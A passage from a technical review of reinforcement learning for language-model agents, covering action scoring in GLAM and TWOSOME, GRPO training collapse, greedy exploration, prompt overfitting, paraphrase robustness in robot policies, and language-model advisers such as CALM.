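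An action's probability depends on the probabilities of its tokens, so the update adjusts all 780 million weights of the language model. Reinforcing "pick up" makes those tokens more likely after similar prompts, relative to the tokens of the other actions. The objective has two more terms. One trains the value head, and the other encourages exploration by giving a small bonus for keeping several actions likely. PPO goes over the 1,280 transitions four times and then collects new ones, so a run of 1.5 million steps contains about 1,170 rounds of collection and training.

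### The bias against longer actions

Multiplying token probabilities penalizes long actions, because each additional token multiplies the score by a number below one. GLAM's actions are all one or two words long, which limits the problem. Tan and colleagues wanted to use actions whose lengths vary more, such as "serve the dish" and "pick up the tomato". Their method, TWOSOME, divides each action's log-probability by its length, which amounts to replacing the product of the probabilities with their geometric mean.

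The length can be the number of tokens or the number of words. The choice matters because a tokenizer may split a word, such as "chop" into "ch" and "op". Tan and colleagues observed that "ch" usually had a probability of up to 20%, but "op" then followed with a probability of 90% to 99%. In the invented example below, "drop" is one token, while "chop" and "pick up" are two tokens each. The last three columns show how often the agent would choose each action.

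| Action | Token probabilities | Product | No normalisation | Per token | Per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| drop | 0.10 | 0.100 | 37% | 15% | 21% |
| chop | 0.10 × 0.95 | 0.095 | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| pick up | 0.15 × 0.50 | 0.075 | 28% | 40% | 58% |

"Pick up" has the most likely first token but the lowest product of token probabilities. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects this, but although the model assigns "chop" and "drop" almost equal probability, it also makes "chop" three times as likely, only because the tokenizer splits one of the words. Tan and colleagues prefer dividing by the number of words, which avoids this error.

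Word normalisation has a similar weakness, however. In "pick up the tomato", the words "up" and "the" may be nearly as predictable as "op". They raise the average without showing that the action is good, so the method can favour wordy actions. Training can correct such a bias, but the bias still affects which actions the agent tries first.

### The cost of each way to choose

Scoring every action guarantees a valid choice and uses all of the pretrained model, including its word probabilities. It also takes a lot of computation, because the model must process each possible action separately. With six actions and 32 copies of the game, GLAM needs 192 of these calculations per step. Carta and colleagues spread them over four copies of Flan-T5 on eight high-end graphics processors, and their experiments used almost 19,000 processor-hours. The method would be impractical for the full range of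 commands in ScienceWorld.

A new action head, with one output per action, requires running the model only once per decision. But it discards the model's word probabilities and starts from random weights, which helps explain why the pretrained Flan-T5 learned slowly with this kind of head. It also limits the agent to a fixed set of actions.

The third option is to let the model write freely and have a program extract the action from the text. The model can then reason before it acts, and nobody has to list the actions in advance. But it has to run a separate calculation for each token, and some of its answers won't contain a valid action. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, point out that an agent writing 500 tokens per step produces 25,000 tokens in a 50-step episode. Generating this text can take up most of the training time.

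### What Flan-T5 learned in BabyAI-Text

In their main experiment, Carta and colleagues trained agents for 1.5 million steps on a mix of five kinds of task in a single room with eight irrelevant objects. The agents had to go to an object, pick one up, put one next to another, carry out two instructions in the right order, or unlock a door. They averaged the results over four runs with different random seeds.

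| Agent | Parameters | Observations | Success after 1.5 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, pretrained, scoring actions | 780 million | Text | About 0.9 |
| Flan-T5 design, mostly random weights, new action head | 780 million | Text | Below 0.2 |
| DRRN | About 1 million | Text | Below 0.2 |
| Small PPO agent | About 1 million | Grid symbols | Almost 0.4 |

The pretrained agent reached a success rate of 80% after 250,000 steps and 90% after about 600,000. Pretraining helped it learn quickly from rewards, not play well from the start. In a test on 1,000 episodes, Flan-T5 without reinforcement learning succeeded 11% of the time, slightly less often than an agent that acted at random (15%). The DRRN and the mostly random network ended at 14% and 17%, so they had learned almost nothing.

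The model's early choices help explain this. When the task was to go to an object, Flan-T5 gave high probability only to turning and going forward, even before any training. It sometimes strongly preferred the wrong direction, but fewer than 100 rounds of PPO corrected that. Carta and colleagues also added three useless actions ("sleep", "do nothing" and "think"), which slowed the other agents but not Flan-T5. After 50,000 steps with nine actions, Flan-T5's success rate was 0.35 higher than the next-best agent's, whereas with only the three useful actions there was almost no gap. Part of the transferred knowledge therefore seems to be which actions are irrelevant to a goal.

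The overall success rate overstates how well the agent did, because easy tasks finish sooner and so make up a larger share of the completed episodes when many games run in parallel. The agent succeeded on only 22% of two-part instructions that used "then" and 17% of those that used "after". If all five kinds of task counted equally, those failures would keep the average below 85% even without the failures on locked doors.

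The network with random weights is an imperfect control. It differs from the pretrained agent in its output layer as well as its weights, and it keeps the pretrained word embeddings. The training settings probably also favoured the pretrained agent. Carta and colleagues took them from earlier work on training language models with PPO and didn't tune them. The learning rate was one millionth, which suits small adjustments to a trained network. If the random network used the same rate, as the description of the settings suggests, it may have had little chance to learn in 1.5 million steps. The comparison shows that pretraining made this training setup work, but it doesn't reliably measure how much pretraining would help compared with a well-tuned network of the same size that starts from random weights.

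When the task was to go to an object, a Flan-T5 with 80 million parameters learned much more slowly than one with 780 million, and its success rate was still much lower after 400,000 steps. Carta and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge from pretraining has a visible effect only when the network is large enough. They tested each model with two seeds.

### TWOSOME in kitchens and living rooms

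TWOSOME uses a larger decoder-only model, the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA, but needs only one GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory. PPO trains only a LoRA correction of 4.2 million parameters, used to choose actions, and a small value network that takes as input the model's representation of the prompt's last token. Tan and colleagues found that training became unstable when they updated the policy several times on the same transitions, as GLAM does, so they used each transition only once.

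They tested the agent on two tasks in Overcooked, a kitchen game, and two in VirtualHome. In the harder VirtualHome task, the agent has to bring milk and chips to the living room, turn on the television and sit down. With both hands full, it can't press the switch, so it must learn to put something down first. The actions, such as "walk to the living room", were larger units than BabyAI's single steps.

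The version with word normalisation learned the best policy on all four tasks. It needed about 10,000 steps for the first Overcooked task and 80,000 for the second. An ordinary PPO agent needed more than 500,000 steps to settle on a policy for the second task, and that policy was not the best one. In VirtualHome, the ordinary agent learned nothing until Tan and colleagues removed all irrelevant actions from its list, and even then it mastered only one task. Length normalisation also made training steadier. Without it, TWOSOME learned quickly at first, but its performance then dropped suddenly and severely on three of the four tasks.

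The comparison with ordinary PPO doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the designers also wrote the prompts to help the language model. One rule was to mention the objects of preferred actions when describing the situation, since language models tend to repeat words from the prompt. For example, mentioning a tomato and then the goal of making a tomato salad raises the probability of "pick up the tomato". Another rule was to reword an action to fit the situation. The ordinary PPO agent couldn't benefit from either rule. Tan and colleagues didn't test a LLaMA with random weights. Each result is also an average of only three seeds.

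The trained agent could also handle new tasks. After learning to heat a pancake, it completed the television task in 97% of attempts, although it had never received a reward for that task. The original LLaMA almost never completed it. The two tasks share a house and many basic actions. Tan and colleagues say a major limitation is that training a small PPO agent from scratch is much faster and cheaper than fine-tuning a language model. TWOSOME is therefore most attractive when steps in the environment are expensive or when one agent has to do many tasks.

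### Models that write before they act

Later work mostly uses decoder-only models that write out some reasoning and then an action. Many studies replace PPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs no value head. The agent attempts the same task several times from the same starting point, and the algorithm compares the results:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

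Rᵢ is the total reward of attempt i, and every token the model wrote in that attempt gets the same advantage. If two of four attempts succeed with a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the advantages are +1 for the successes and −1 for the failures. If all four fail, as happens when the agent never opens the red door, every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no direction for learning.

Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2025), in *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, used a version of GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B, an instruction-tuned model with three billion parameters. In Frozen Lake, one of their two games, the agent must cross a 4 by 4 grid to a goal without stepping into a hole. The trained model's average reward over eight training runs was 0.57, compared with 0.38 for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 without this training. The smaller model could write up to 200 tokens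 before each move, and the larger one up to 4,096.

This shows that practice can make up for a large difference in model size on a narrow task. But part of the improvement came from learning to state moves in the required format, rather than from better planning. Before training, the small model averaged −0.16. Frozen Lake itself gives only rewards of 0 or 1, so the negative average must come from the 0.5 penalty for each invalid action.

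The results on the other game, Snake, were much worse. The reward was 1 for eating an apple and −3 for a collision. The eight trained agents averaged −1.49, slightly below the untrained 72-billion-parameter model's −1.26. Their scores varied widely, and the best was 0.45. A deep Q-network trained only on this game scored 4.58. Dilkes and colleagues suspect that the language model explored too little, so success depended on chance discoveries early in training. Crediting every step with the result of the whole episode may have made this worse, because poor moves in a good episode also get positive credit.

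Training could also make the model ignore its prompt. In a variant of Snake, the prompt described the apples as poisonous, and eating one lost a point. The best Snake agent kept going for them and did considerably worse than the original model. Across all eight runs, the average drop was small compared with the variation, so this failure is possible but not typical.

### Collapse into repetitive reasoning

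In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how such training fails over time. They trained half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on three small games and a three-billion-parameter one on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The games were Frozen Lake, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and a gambling task with a choice between two options with uncertain payoffs. In each round, an agent made 16 attempts at each of eight starting situations.

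In the gambling task and Sokoban, the agents improved at first and then collapsed. On the gambling task, they gave varied reasons for their choices early in training but later repeated nearly the same phrases every time. Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap. They attribute it to training that reinforces whatever reasoning happened to precede a reward, so that reasoning becomes more common in the next round and leaves fewer alternatives to learn from. PPO collapsed later than GRPO on these two tasks, probably because its value estimates made the learning signal smoother. GRPO was steadier than PPO on Frozen Lake, where the ice makes moves unpredictable and values are hard to estimate. Both methods worked on WebShop, where the model already did well at the start.

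Warning signs usually preceded the collapse. In the PPO run on Frozen Lake, the variation in reward between attempts fell sharply at round 40, but the average reward didn't collapse until round 90. A sudden jump in gradient size typically marked the point after which the agent was unlikely to recover.

The main remedy uses the first of these warning signs. It trains the agent only on the starting situations where the reward varies most between attempts. The agent sometimes solves these and sometimes fails, so there are successes to compare with failures. On Frozen Lake, training PPO on the most variable 75% of situations delayed the collapse from round 100 to round 140, and training on only the most variable half prevented it during the experiment. The full remedy also removes a penalty for drifting away from the original model and relaxes PPO's upper clipping limit.

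These changes didn't preserve the agents' reasoning. Over 200 rounds on Sokoban, the average length of the written reasoning shrank from 307 tokens to 90. Reasoning also did little for performance. An agent with reasoning solved 21.5% of the puzzles, compared with 20.7% for one without it. When the objects were shown with unfamiliar symbols, the agent without reasoning did better (26.2% against 18.8%). Wang and colleagues suggest that a reward for the final result alone doesn't distinguish good reasoning from lucky trial and error. They found successful episodes in which the reasoning was incoherent or described things that weren't there.

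Reasoning was more useful in the gambling task, where knowledge from text mattered directly. The options were named after professions. The agent trained on a safe "teacher" and a risky but better-paying "engineer", then had to choose between a "librarian" and a "trader". It chose correctly every time with reasoning and 81% of the time without it. When the payoffs contradicted the names' usual associations, the success rates fell to 68% with reasoning and 56% without it. Written reasoning seems to help the model apply associations from its pretraining, at least when a single decision determines the outcome.

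### Reasoning that ignores the situation

Researchers often monitor this kind of training by measuring entropy, which here means how varied the model's writing is. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, show that this can miss a serious failure. An agent may phrase its reasoning in many ways while never referring to the particular problem. At the red door, it might write "I should consider my goal and move carefully towards it" in a dozen versions, all of which would suit a purple door or a green ball equally well. They call this template collapse, and describe it with a standard identity:

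H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z|X)

H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning Z. H(Z|X), which the usual entropy measures track, is the variety that remains when the input X is fixed. The mutual information I(X; Z) is how much the reasoning reveals about the input. In template collapse, H(Z|X) stays high while I(X; Z) falls towards zero.

Their test for this needs no additional model. It takes a piece of reasoning and calculates the probability the agent assigns to it after each prompt in the batch. If the reasoning depends on the situation, the prompt that produced it should usually give it the highest probability. With 64 prompts, generic reasoning would match the right one only 1.6% of the time. In their experiments, this kind of measure fell well before performance did. Across training runs, the best version correlated with success at 0.39, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures.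 That correlation is only moderate, so the measure is more useful as a warning than as a predictor of success.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to a lack of variation in rewards. When all attempts at a problem get similar rewards, the advantages are close to zero and the rewards barely affect the weights. The training objective also contains terms that keep the model close to its original behaviour and its writing varied. These terms act with the same strength on every problem, so when rewards barely vary, they dominate the update and reduce the differences between responses to different problems. To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues sorted the problems into four groups by how much the reward varied and trained a separate agent on each. The less the reward varied, the less often the agents succeeded and the less their reasoning depended on the input.

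Their remedy again selects problems whose rewards vary, but the number it keeps depends on how the variation is distributed. The table shows each model's highest success rate during training, in percent.

| Qwen2.5 model and algorithm | Sokoban, unfiltered | Sokoban, filtered | Frozen Lake, unfiltered | Frozen Lake, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, PPO | 3.3 | 26.2 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| 3 billion, PPO | 12.9 | 28.9 | 67.0 | 77.9 |
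| 3 billion, GRPO | 12.1 | 21.1 | 70.9 | 67.9 |
| 7 billion, PPO | 42.4 | 47.3 | 85.0 | 84.4 |

Filtering helped a lot on Sokoban but made little consistent difference on Frozen Lake. It also shortened each training round by 26% to 41%, because the model learned from fewer attempts.

Part of the gain on Sokoban may come from poor settings for the unfiltered agents. In a separate test with the 3-billion-parameter model and 128 attempts per round, making 16 attempts at each of eight puzzles gave a success rate of 15.6% without filtering and 23.6% with it. But making one attempt at each of 128 puzzles also gave 23.6% without filtering. The best unfiltered setting reached 24.2% and the best filtered one 27.4%, a much smaller advantage than in the table. The filter also stopped helping on Frozen Lake when the outcome of each move depended mostly on chance, because the variation in reward was then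 mostly noise.

### Greedy exploration

An agent can also fail by settling on a strategy too early. Schmied and colleagues studied this in a game where the player presses one of several coloured buttons each turn, and each button has a different average payout. A good player tries every button before choosing a favourite. The players were Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and their prompts included the results of their earlier presses.

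Even when the models wrote out their reasoning, the smallest tried an average of four of the ten buttons in 50 presses, and the two larger ones tried 6.5. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about a quarter of the buttons. They mostly stopped exploring after ten presses and kept to the best button they had found. The smallest model also tended to repeat whatever action appeared most often in its prompt, even when the payouts were low. The largest mostly avoided this but was still greedy.

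The problem persisted even when the model knew a better strategy. The researchers asked the largest model to use the upper confidence bound (UCB) method, which scores each button by its average payout plus a bonus that is larger for buttons tried less often. The model identified the highest-scoring button in 87% of its written calculations. In those correct cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and chose the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time (64% in the paper's introduction). Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap.

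Reinforcement learning reduced the greediness but didn't remove it. After 30,000 updates, the share of buttons the smallest model tried had risen by 12 percentage points. Adding a reward of 1 for each new button during training had a larger effect, raising the share from about 50% to 70%. When a program pressed every button once at the start, the largest model, without any training, played almost as well as the UCB method, so it could evidently use the information well but didn't gather it on its own.

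Greediness might also explain why Carta and colleagues' agent never learned to unlock doors. In their mixture of tasks, walking to objects and picking them up soon brought rewards, and PPO reinforced those behaviors. Unlocking a door required a long sequence of actions that had not yet brought a reward. This is a conjecture, since they tested a different model and didn't measure its exploration in this way.

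Schmied and colleagues also tried imitation. They generated 32,000 episodes of the UCB method playing the button game and trained the smallest Gemma model to copy them. The model then performed about as well as UCB, with or without written reasoning. When a good exploration strategy is available as a program, training the model to copy it can be more effective than relying on the model to discover one from rewards.

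## What happens when the wording, the prompt or the language changes

An agent that uses its knowledge of language should behave the same way when its input is reworded without changing the meaning. An agent that can follow the instruction "open the red door" should also be able to follow "open the crimson door". The agents that read random codes in place of text would fail this test. Agents built on language models do better, but often not nearly as well as their knowledge of language would suggest.

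### New words in BabyAI-Text

Carta and colleagues trained Flan-T5 with PPO in BabyAI-Text, then changed the vocabulary and tested the agent without further training. The table shows success rates averaged over two training runs, with 1,000 test episodes each.

| Test | Trained Flan-T5 | Original Flan-T5 | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks, original wording | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Mixed tasks, new nouns | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
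| Mixed tasks, invented nouns and colours | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Mixed tasks, synonyms for the actions | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Pick up one object and then another | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Go to an object, only the actions in French | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Go to an object, everything in French | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

The paper tested new nouns, changing keys to chairs and boxes to cars, and invented words, changing a red key to a "faze dax". Neither change mattered much, although the paper is inconsistent about the invented words. Its text gives a 13% drop in success, while its results table shows a drop of only one point.

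The agent had evidently learned what "2 steps left" means and how to find the object named in the goal among those listed in the observation. Neither skill depends on knowing what a ball is. The replacements were the same in the goal and the observation, so an agent could match them as arbitrary strings. Only the unlocking task requires knowing what an object's name means, and the agent had never learned that task. These tests therefore couldn't show whether it kept any knowledge about keys.

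Replacing the action names with synonyms reduced success far more. When "go forward" became "move ahead" and "pick up" became "take", success fell by 87%, to slightly below random choice. Carta and colleagues used only synonyms that Flan-T5 had accepted as equivalent when asked, so the relevant knowledge was in the weights but had little effect on the policy. The trained agent still outperformed the original model, which they interpret as some transfer, but random choice did at least as well, and the 99% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.24. PPO had adjusted the probabilities of six particular phrases, and its objective did not require the same adjustment for their synonyms.

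Another experiment suggests that these phrases had become little more than labels. Carta and colleagues swapped the effects of "turn left" and "turn right" before training. The agent did worse at first, then learned about as fast as usual. The agent's initial preferences come from the ordinary meanings of the action names, but training can easily overwrite them.

The new task combination, picking up two objects in order, is a weak test of whether the agent can combine skills, because the agent had mostly failed even at the two-part instructions it was trained on.

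Flan-T5 was pretrained on several languages and can translate simple French sentences. With everything in French, the agent did much worse than chance, but so did the original model, so reinforcement learning didn't cause that failure. With only the actions in French, the original model scored 0.26 and the trained one 0.15, so training in English made the agent worse at choosing among French actions. Carta and colleagues nevertheless read the 0.15 as a sign that training carries over to related words in other languages, because it beats the result with everything in French.

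### Prompt overfitting

A team that included several of GLAM's developers then kept the game's vocabulary the same and changed the layout of the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (Aissi, Romac and colleagues, 2024) defines prompt overfitting for a set of prompt formats that all preserve the information needed to act, so that the best possible policy earns the same reward with any of them. A policy trained with one format overfits if its expected reward is significantly lower with another format from the set.

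They used four formats in training and kept a fifth for testing:

- P0 lists the possible actions, the goal, the observation and the inventory, each on its own line.
- P1 gives the same items in a different order.
- P2 wraps each item in opening and closing tags, like an XML file.
- P3 puts everything into a paragraph of ordinary prose.
- P4, the test format, renames and reorders the items and adds a section for context.

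The main models were Flan-T5 (78 million and 780 million parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion), a decoder-only model. Each was trained with PPO for 500,000 steps in BabyAI-Text and in TWC-Medium, with five random seeds. TWC-Medium is a text game about tidying a house, in which common sense helps the player decide where objects such as a clean mug belong.

Both Flan-T5 models trained on P0 succeeded in more than 90% of TWC-Medium episodes with that format, compared with at most 45% before training. Their success rate fell by over 30% when the format changed to P3 in TWC-Medium or P2 in BabyAI-Text. In one BabyAI-Text episode with P2, the 780-million-parameter agent alternated between two actions four times before it started towards the goal. Success rates also fell for larger models in the tidying game. The seven-billion-parameter LLaMA's rate dropped from 0.90 with P0 to between 0.72 and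 0.79 with the other formats, and that of a 2.7-billion-parameter Flan-T5 dropped from 0.93 to as low as 0.74.

These losses are serious, but most of what the agents learned carried over. The table gives the average success rate across P0 to P3.

| Flan-T5 model and game | Before training | Trained on P0 | Trained on P0 to P3 | Trained on P0 with contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 million, TWC-Medium | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
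| 780 million, TWC-Medium | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 78 million, BabyAI-Text | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 780 million, BabyAI-Text | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

To find the cause, Aissi and colleagues compared the vectors that a model computes for its prompts, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Prompts that described different situations in the same format had a similarity of about 0.99, while prompts that described the same situation in two formats averaged only 0.38 to 0.55, depending on the model. The vectors therefore reflected the format much more than the content, and training with PPO barely changed this.

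But that finding doesn't fully explain the failures. After training on all four formats, the similarity across formats was just as low, yet success in the tidying game was about the same with each. A network can evidently represent the formats differently and still act consistently. Aissi and colleagues also estimated which parts of the prompt most affected the choice of action, and these differed between formats even after training on all four.

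### The contrastive remedy

To make the vectors depend more on content, Aissi and colleagues added a second term to the PPO loss:

L = L_PPO + αC, where C = max(0, d_same − d_different + 1)

Here d_same is the squared distance between the vectors for one situation in two formats, and d_different is the squared distance between the vectors for two situations in the same format. The penalty is zero when d_same is smaller than d_different by at least 1. The researchers set α to 0.5, averaged C over pairs of formats and applied it to the vector of the prompt's first token. The agent played only with P0, and the other formats affected training only through C.

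The similarity between formats rose to between 0.81 and 0.94. In the tidying game, the smaller Flan-T5 scored 0.92 on the unseen format, P4, compared with 0.77 after ordinary training on the four familiar formats. The larger Flan-T5 scored 0.86 compared with 0.80, and GPT-Neo scored 0.76 compared with 0.66. The advantage is clearest for the smallest model. On the familiar formats, ordinary training on all four achieved most of the same gain and did slightly better for the larger Flan-T5 in BabyAI-Text.

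The contrastive loss also improved answers to questions about the tidying game. Accuracy in choosing the right object for a chore was 49% before training, 50% after training on all formats and 63% with the contrastive loss. Accuracy in counting objects was 9%, 25% and 52% in the same three conditions. Aissi and colleagues take this as evidence of better knowledge of the environment, but it could also mean that the network had become less sensitive to how a question was laid out.

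Later studies of language models trained with rewards found similar limits. *SATQuest* (2025) used logic problems that a program can check. Models trained on problems in a mathematical notation improved on larger problems in that notation, but the improvement carried over only weakly to the same kind of problem written as a story or in a standard file format. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that training carried over well to harder tasks in the same environment but less well to new environments, especially when the format of observations and actions changed. Training on a mixture of environments gave a better overall balance.

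Imitation can cause the same problem. Fu, He and colleagues (2025) found in *AgentRefine* that agents trained on existing collections of demonstrations did well in the environments those collections covered and failed in others. Their remedy combined many synthetic environments with examples of a model correcting its own mistakes.

### An irrelevant remark about the weather

An agent can also be sensitive to words unrelated to its task. Zhao and colleagues tested this by varying the task descriptions given to CoTA-DT, their Llama-based agent, in a task where a point moves across a plane towards a target. Returns are negative, and values closer to zero are better.

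| Description | Return |
|---|---|
| "Navigate to position (-0.75, 0.93), distance 1.19, heading northwest" | −7.9 |
| "goal (-0.75, 0.93)" | −8.8 |
| The first description with "the weather is nice today" inserted | −11.5 |

The remark about the weather lowered performance more than removing everything except the coordinates. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless call the performance "remarkably stable" because, they say, the spread is well within the variation between training runs of related methods. Their own results don't support this, since the remark lowered performance by 3.6, while the standard deviations of those methods on this task range from 0.3 to 0.8.

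The loss is also large compared with the differences between methods. CoTA-DT beat its strongest rival, which scored −8.7, by only 0.8. A version of CoTA-DT trained without matching its task codes to descriptions scored −12.3, so one irrelevant phrase removed about four-fifths of the benefit of matching.

This task may make the danger look greater than it is. Episodes end after 20 steps, just when CoTA-DT would first update its task code, so the agent cannot correct a bad start. It might recover on longer tasks, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test that. A program also wrote all the training descriptions from fixed templates, so the model got no practice at ignoring remarks.

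### Reworded instructions for robots

Vision-language-action models are pretrained image-and-text models that engineers train further to output robot actions. Researchers usually test them on LIBERO, a benchmark with four suites of ten tasks in which a simulated arm moves household objects. A policy typically trains on one fixed instruction per task and is tested with the same instructions, so a high score doesn't show whether the policy can follow other wordings.

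In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) reworded the instructions given to ten policies, and average success fell by 25.3 points. Only one of the seven kinds of change they tried, which included new camera angles and lighting, caused a smaller drop. But the drop was relatively small at least partly because the policies ignored the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT, a strong policy, did about as well with no instruction as it had before on the suite where it fetches named objects. When the researchers asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where the training instruction had been to pick up the alphabet soup, the policies tended to carry out the original task. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) also reports policies whose outputs stayed the same when the instruction was nonsense.

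A low cost of rewording is therefore good news only if the policy depends on the instruction. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, measured that dependence by giving a policy the instruction for another task in the same suite and checking whether it still completed the original one:

language share = (success with right instruction − success with wrong instruction) / success with right instruction

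OpenVLA-OFT had a language share of 2% on the suite of named objects and 100% on LIBERO-Goal, where ten different tasks share one scene. Rewording the instructions clearly lowered its success only on LIBERO-Goal, by 10.4 points. The older OpenVLA had a language share of at least 97% on every suite, and rewording lowered its success much more. On LIBERO-Spatial, where the instruction says which of two bowls to move, a single paraphrase cut its success from 85.6% to 47.6%. Its success fell by 48 points with new sentence structures, 29 with typing errors and odd capitals, and 15 with substitute words.

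Those paraphrases kept every reference to an object. LIBERO-Para, a benchmark of 4,092 paraphrases for LIBERO-Goal, also changes how the instruction refers to objects, and OpenVLA-OFT lost about 33 points there. The seven policies in the benchmark's original study lost between 22 and 52 points. A policy that copes well with visual changes doesn't necessarily cope well with new wording. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), the policy that coped best with LIBERO-Plus's changes came only fourth on LIBERO-Para.

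Object names matter more to these robots than to Flan-T5 in BabyAI-Text, because a robot has to connect a word in the goal with something in an image, while Flan-T5 could match it with the same word in the observation. Kurihara and Sunamoto (2026), in *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion*, studied this connection in the policy GR00T N1.7. In one task, the policy had to take the bowl on the wooden cabinet and leave the one on the stove.

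When the instruction used an untrained synonym for the cabinet, such as "sideboard", the arm approached the correct bowl in 223 of 250 episodes. With invented words it did so in only 4 of 150, so the policy was using the meaning of the synonym. But it completed the task in just 67.6% of episodes with synonyms, compared with 100% with the original word. The arm reached the correct bowl in most of the failed episodes and approached the other bowl in none of them.

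Kurihara and Sunamoto then tested the five synonyms that had caused the most trouble in this task and a companion task. They replaced each synonym's internal vectors with those of the original word, just before the part of the network that connects the language model to the action generator. Completions rose from 158 to 244 out of 250. Pretrained knowledge was enough to choose the object, but carrying out the movement still depended on the exact word used in training.

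### Training on varied wording

Li and colleagues provide the clearest test of whether training on more wordings helps. They fine-tuned OpenVLA with LoRA on its LIBERO-Spatial demonstrations, replacing the instructions with 210 paraphrases. A control model received the same amount of extra training with the original instructions. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Version of OpenVLA | Original instruction | Paraphrases in the training set | Withheld paraphrases |
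|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 85.6 | 47.6 | 57.6 |
| Further training, original instructions | 82.8 | 50.8 | 56.4 |
| Further training, paraphrases | 81.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 |

The varied wording produced the improvement, since extra training alone did almost nothing in the control. The policy still used its instructions, because it succeeded in only 2.8% of episodes when given the wrong one. The extra training took about an hour. Querying the original policy with three paraphrases at every step and choosing the most central action raised success only to 53.2%.

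A language model wrote all the paraphrases, including the withheld ones, and one of the researchers judged that about a third of those used in the tests changed the task. The losses were similar without them. The tests didn't use a physical robot or instructions written by ordinary users. Typing errors, which the training set didn't include, still seemed to lower the improved policy's performance by about seven points.

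Varied wording also helped in other experiments. *CoTinyVLA* (2026) trained a small policy with 20 paraphrases of each instruction. Without them, the policy scored 12.3 points lower on reworded instructions but no lower on the six kinds of visual and physical change. Kurihara and Sunamoto fixed their policy's trouble with the cabinet by training only the connecting part of the network on a few alternative words. The fix also worked for synonyms that weren't used in that training.

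Changes to the network's design can also recover some of the loss without training on paraphrases. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents a method that trains only on the original instructions. In the comparison published in *CoBoVLA* (2026), the method raised the VLA-Adapter policy's score on LIBERO-Para from 46.3% to 70.9%. The improved policy scored 98.0% with the standard instructions, so more than half of the original gap between standard and paraphrased instructions remained.

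## The language model as adviser and demonstrator

A language model can also help an agent without being part of it, by supplying demonstrations, suggested actions or subgoals while the agent's own small network learns. In most of these methods, the finished agent runs without the language model, so a model with billions of parameters can help train a controller that responds in milliseconds. However, the agent has to handle errors in the model's advice.

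Advice can enter the reinforcement-learning loop at several points:

- Before practice starts, recordings of the adviser's play can fill the replay buffer, the store of old transitions that the agent learns from.
- During exploration, the adviser can pick some of the actions that the agent would otherwise pick at random.
- At each step, it can shorten the list of actions that the agent chooses from.
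- During each update, it can pull the policy towards the advised actions as well as the rewarded ones.

Language models can advise agents in many ways. In *LLM-Explorer* (2025), one language model summarises how training is going and a second sets the exploration probabilities for the next few episodes. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025), GPT-4o reviews the agent's past episodes, identifies the critical moments and corrects the actions taken there. In *Words as Beacons*, the adviser gives subgoals instead of actions, and only during training.

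### CALM: a shorter list of commands

Zork I recognises 697 words, which allows more than 200 billion four-word commands, nearly all of them nonsense. DRRN agents usually choose from the simulator's list of valid commands instead. *Keep CALM and Explore* (Yao, Rao and colleagues, 2020) replaced that list with suggestions from a language model.

"Keep CALM and Explore" (Yao et al., 2020) trains GPT-2 on transcripts of people playing text games, none of them from the 28 test games. Singh and colleagues later used similar transcripts for DistilBERT. At each step, GPT-2 takes the last two observations and the command between them, and proposes the 30 most likely next commands. A small classifier uses the game's replies to filter out useless commands, and a deep reinforcement relevance network (DRRN) picks from the rest. The DRRN is the only part that learns from the game's rewards.

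| Commands on offer | Who chooses | Average score (% of maximum) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's list of valid commands | DRRN | 13.0 |
| GPT-2's suggestions | DRRN | 9.4 |
| Suggestions from GPT-2 without pretraining | DRRN | 6.8 |
| Commands from hand-written rules | The same rules | 5.6 |
| GPT-2's suggestions | Random choice | 1.8 |

General pretraining added 2.6 points, although the version without it had only one training run per game. The transcripts mattered at least as much, since GPT-2 without them couldn't produce commands the games accepted. Even with the transcripts, GPT-2's suggestions were nearly useless until an agent learned to choose among them.

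The agent can choose only from the 30 commands that CALM suggests, so no amount of practice will teach it to use a command missing from that list. On the game Pentari, the agent scored 0 with CALM, while a DRRN with the simulator's list scored 27.2. On Inhumane, the CALM agent did better, scoring 25.7 while the DRRN with the simulator's list scored 0.7, perhaps because GPT-2 leaves out valid but pointless commands such as "throw egg at sword". Across all the games, the CALM agent's best scores at any point in training averaged 14.7%. The shortened list often allowed better play, which the DRRN failed to repeat.

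### An adviser written as a program

CALM runs a language model at every step. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, Kadkol and Wong (2026) use one only a few times, to write a program they call an advice policy, which then gives the advice.

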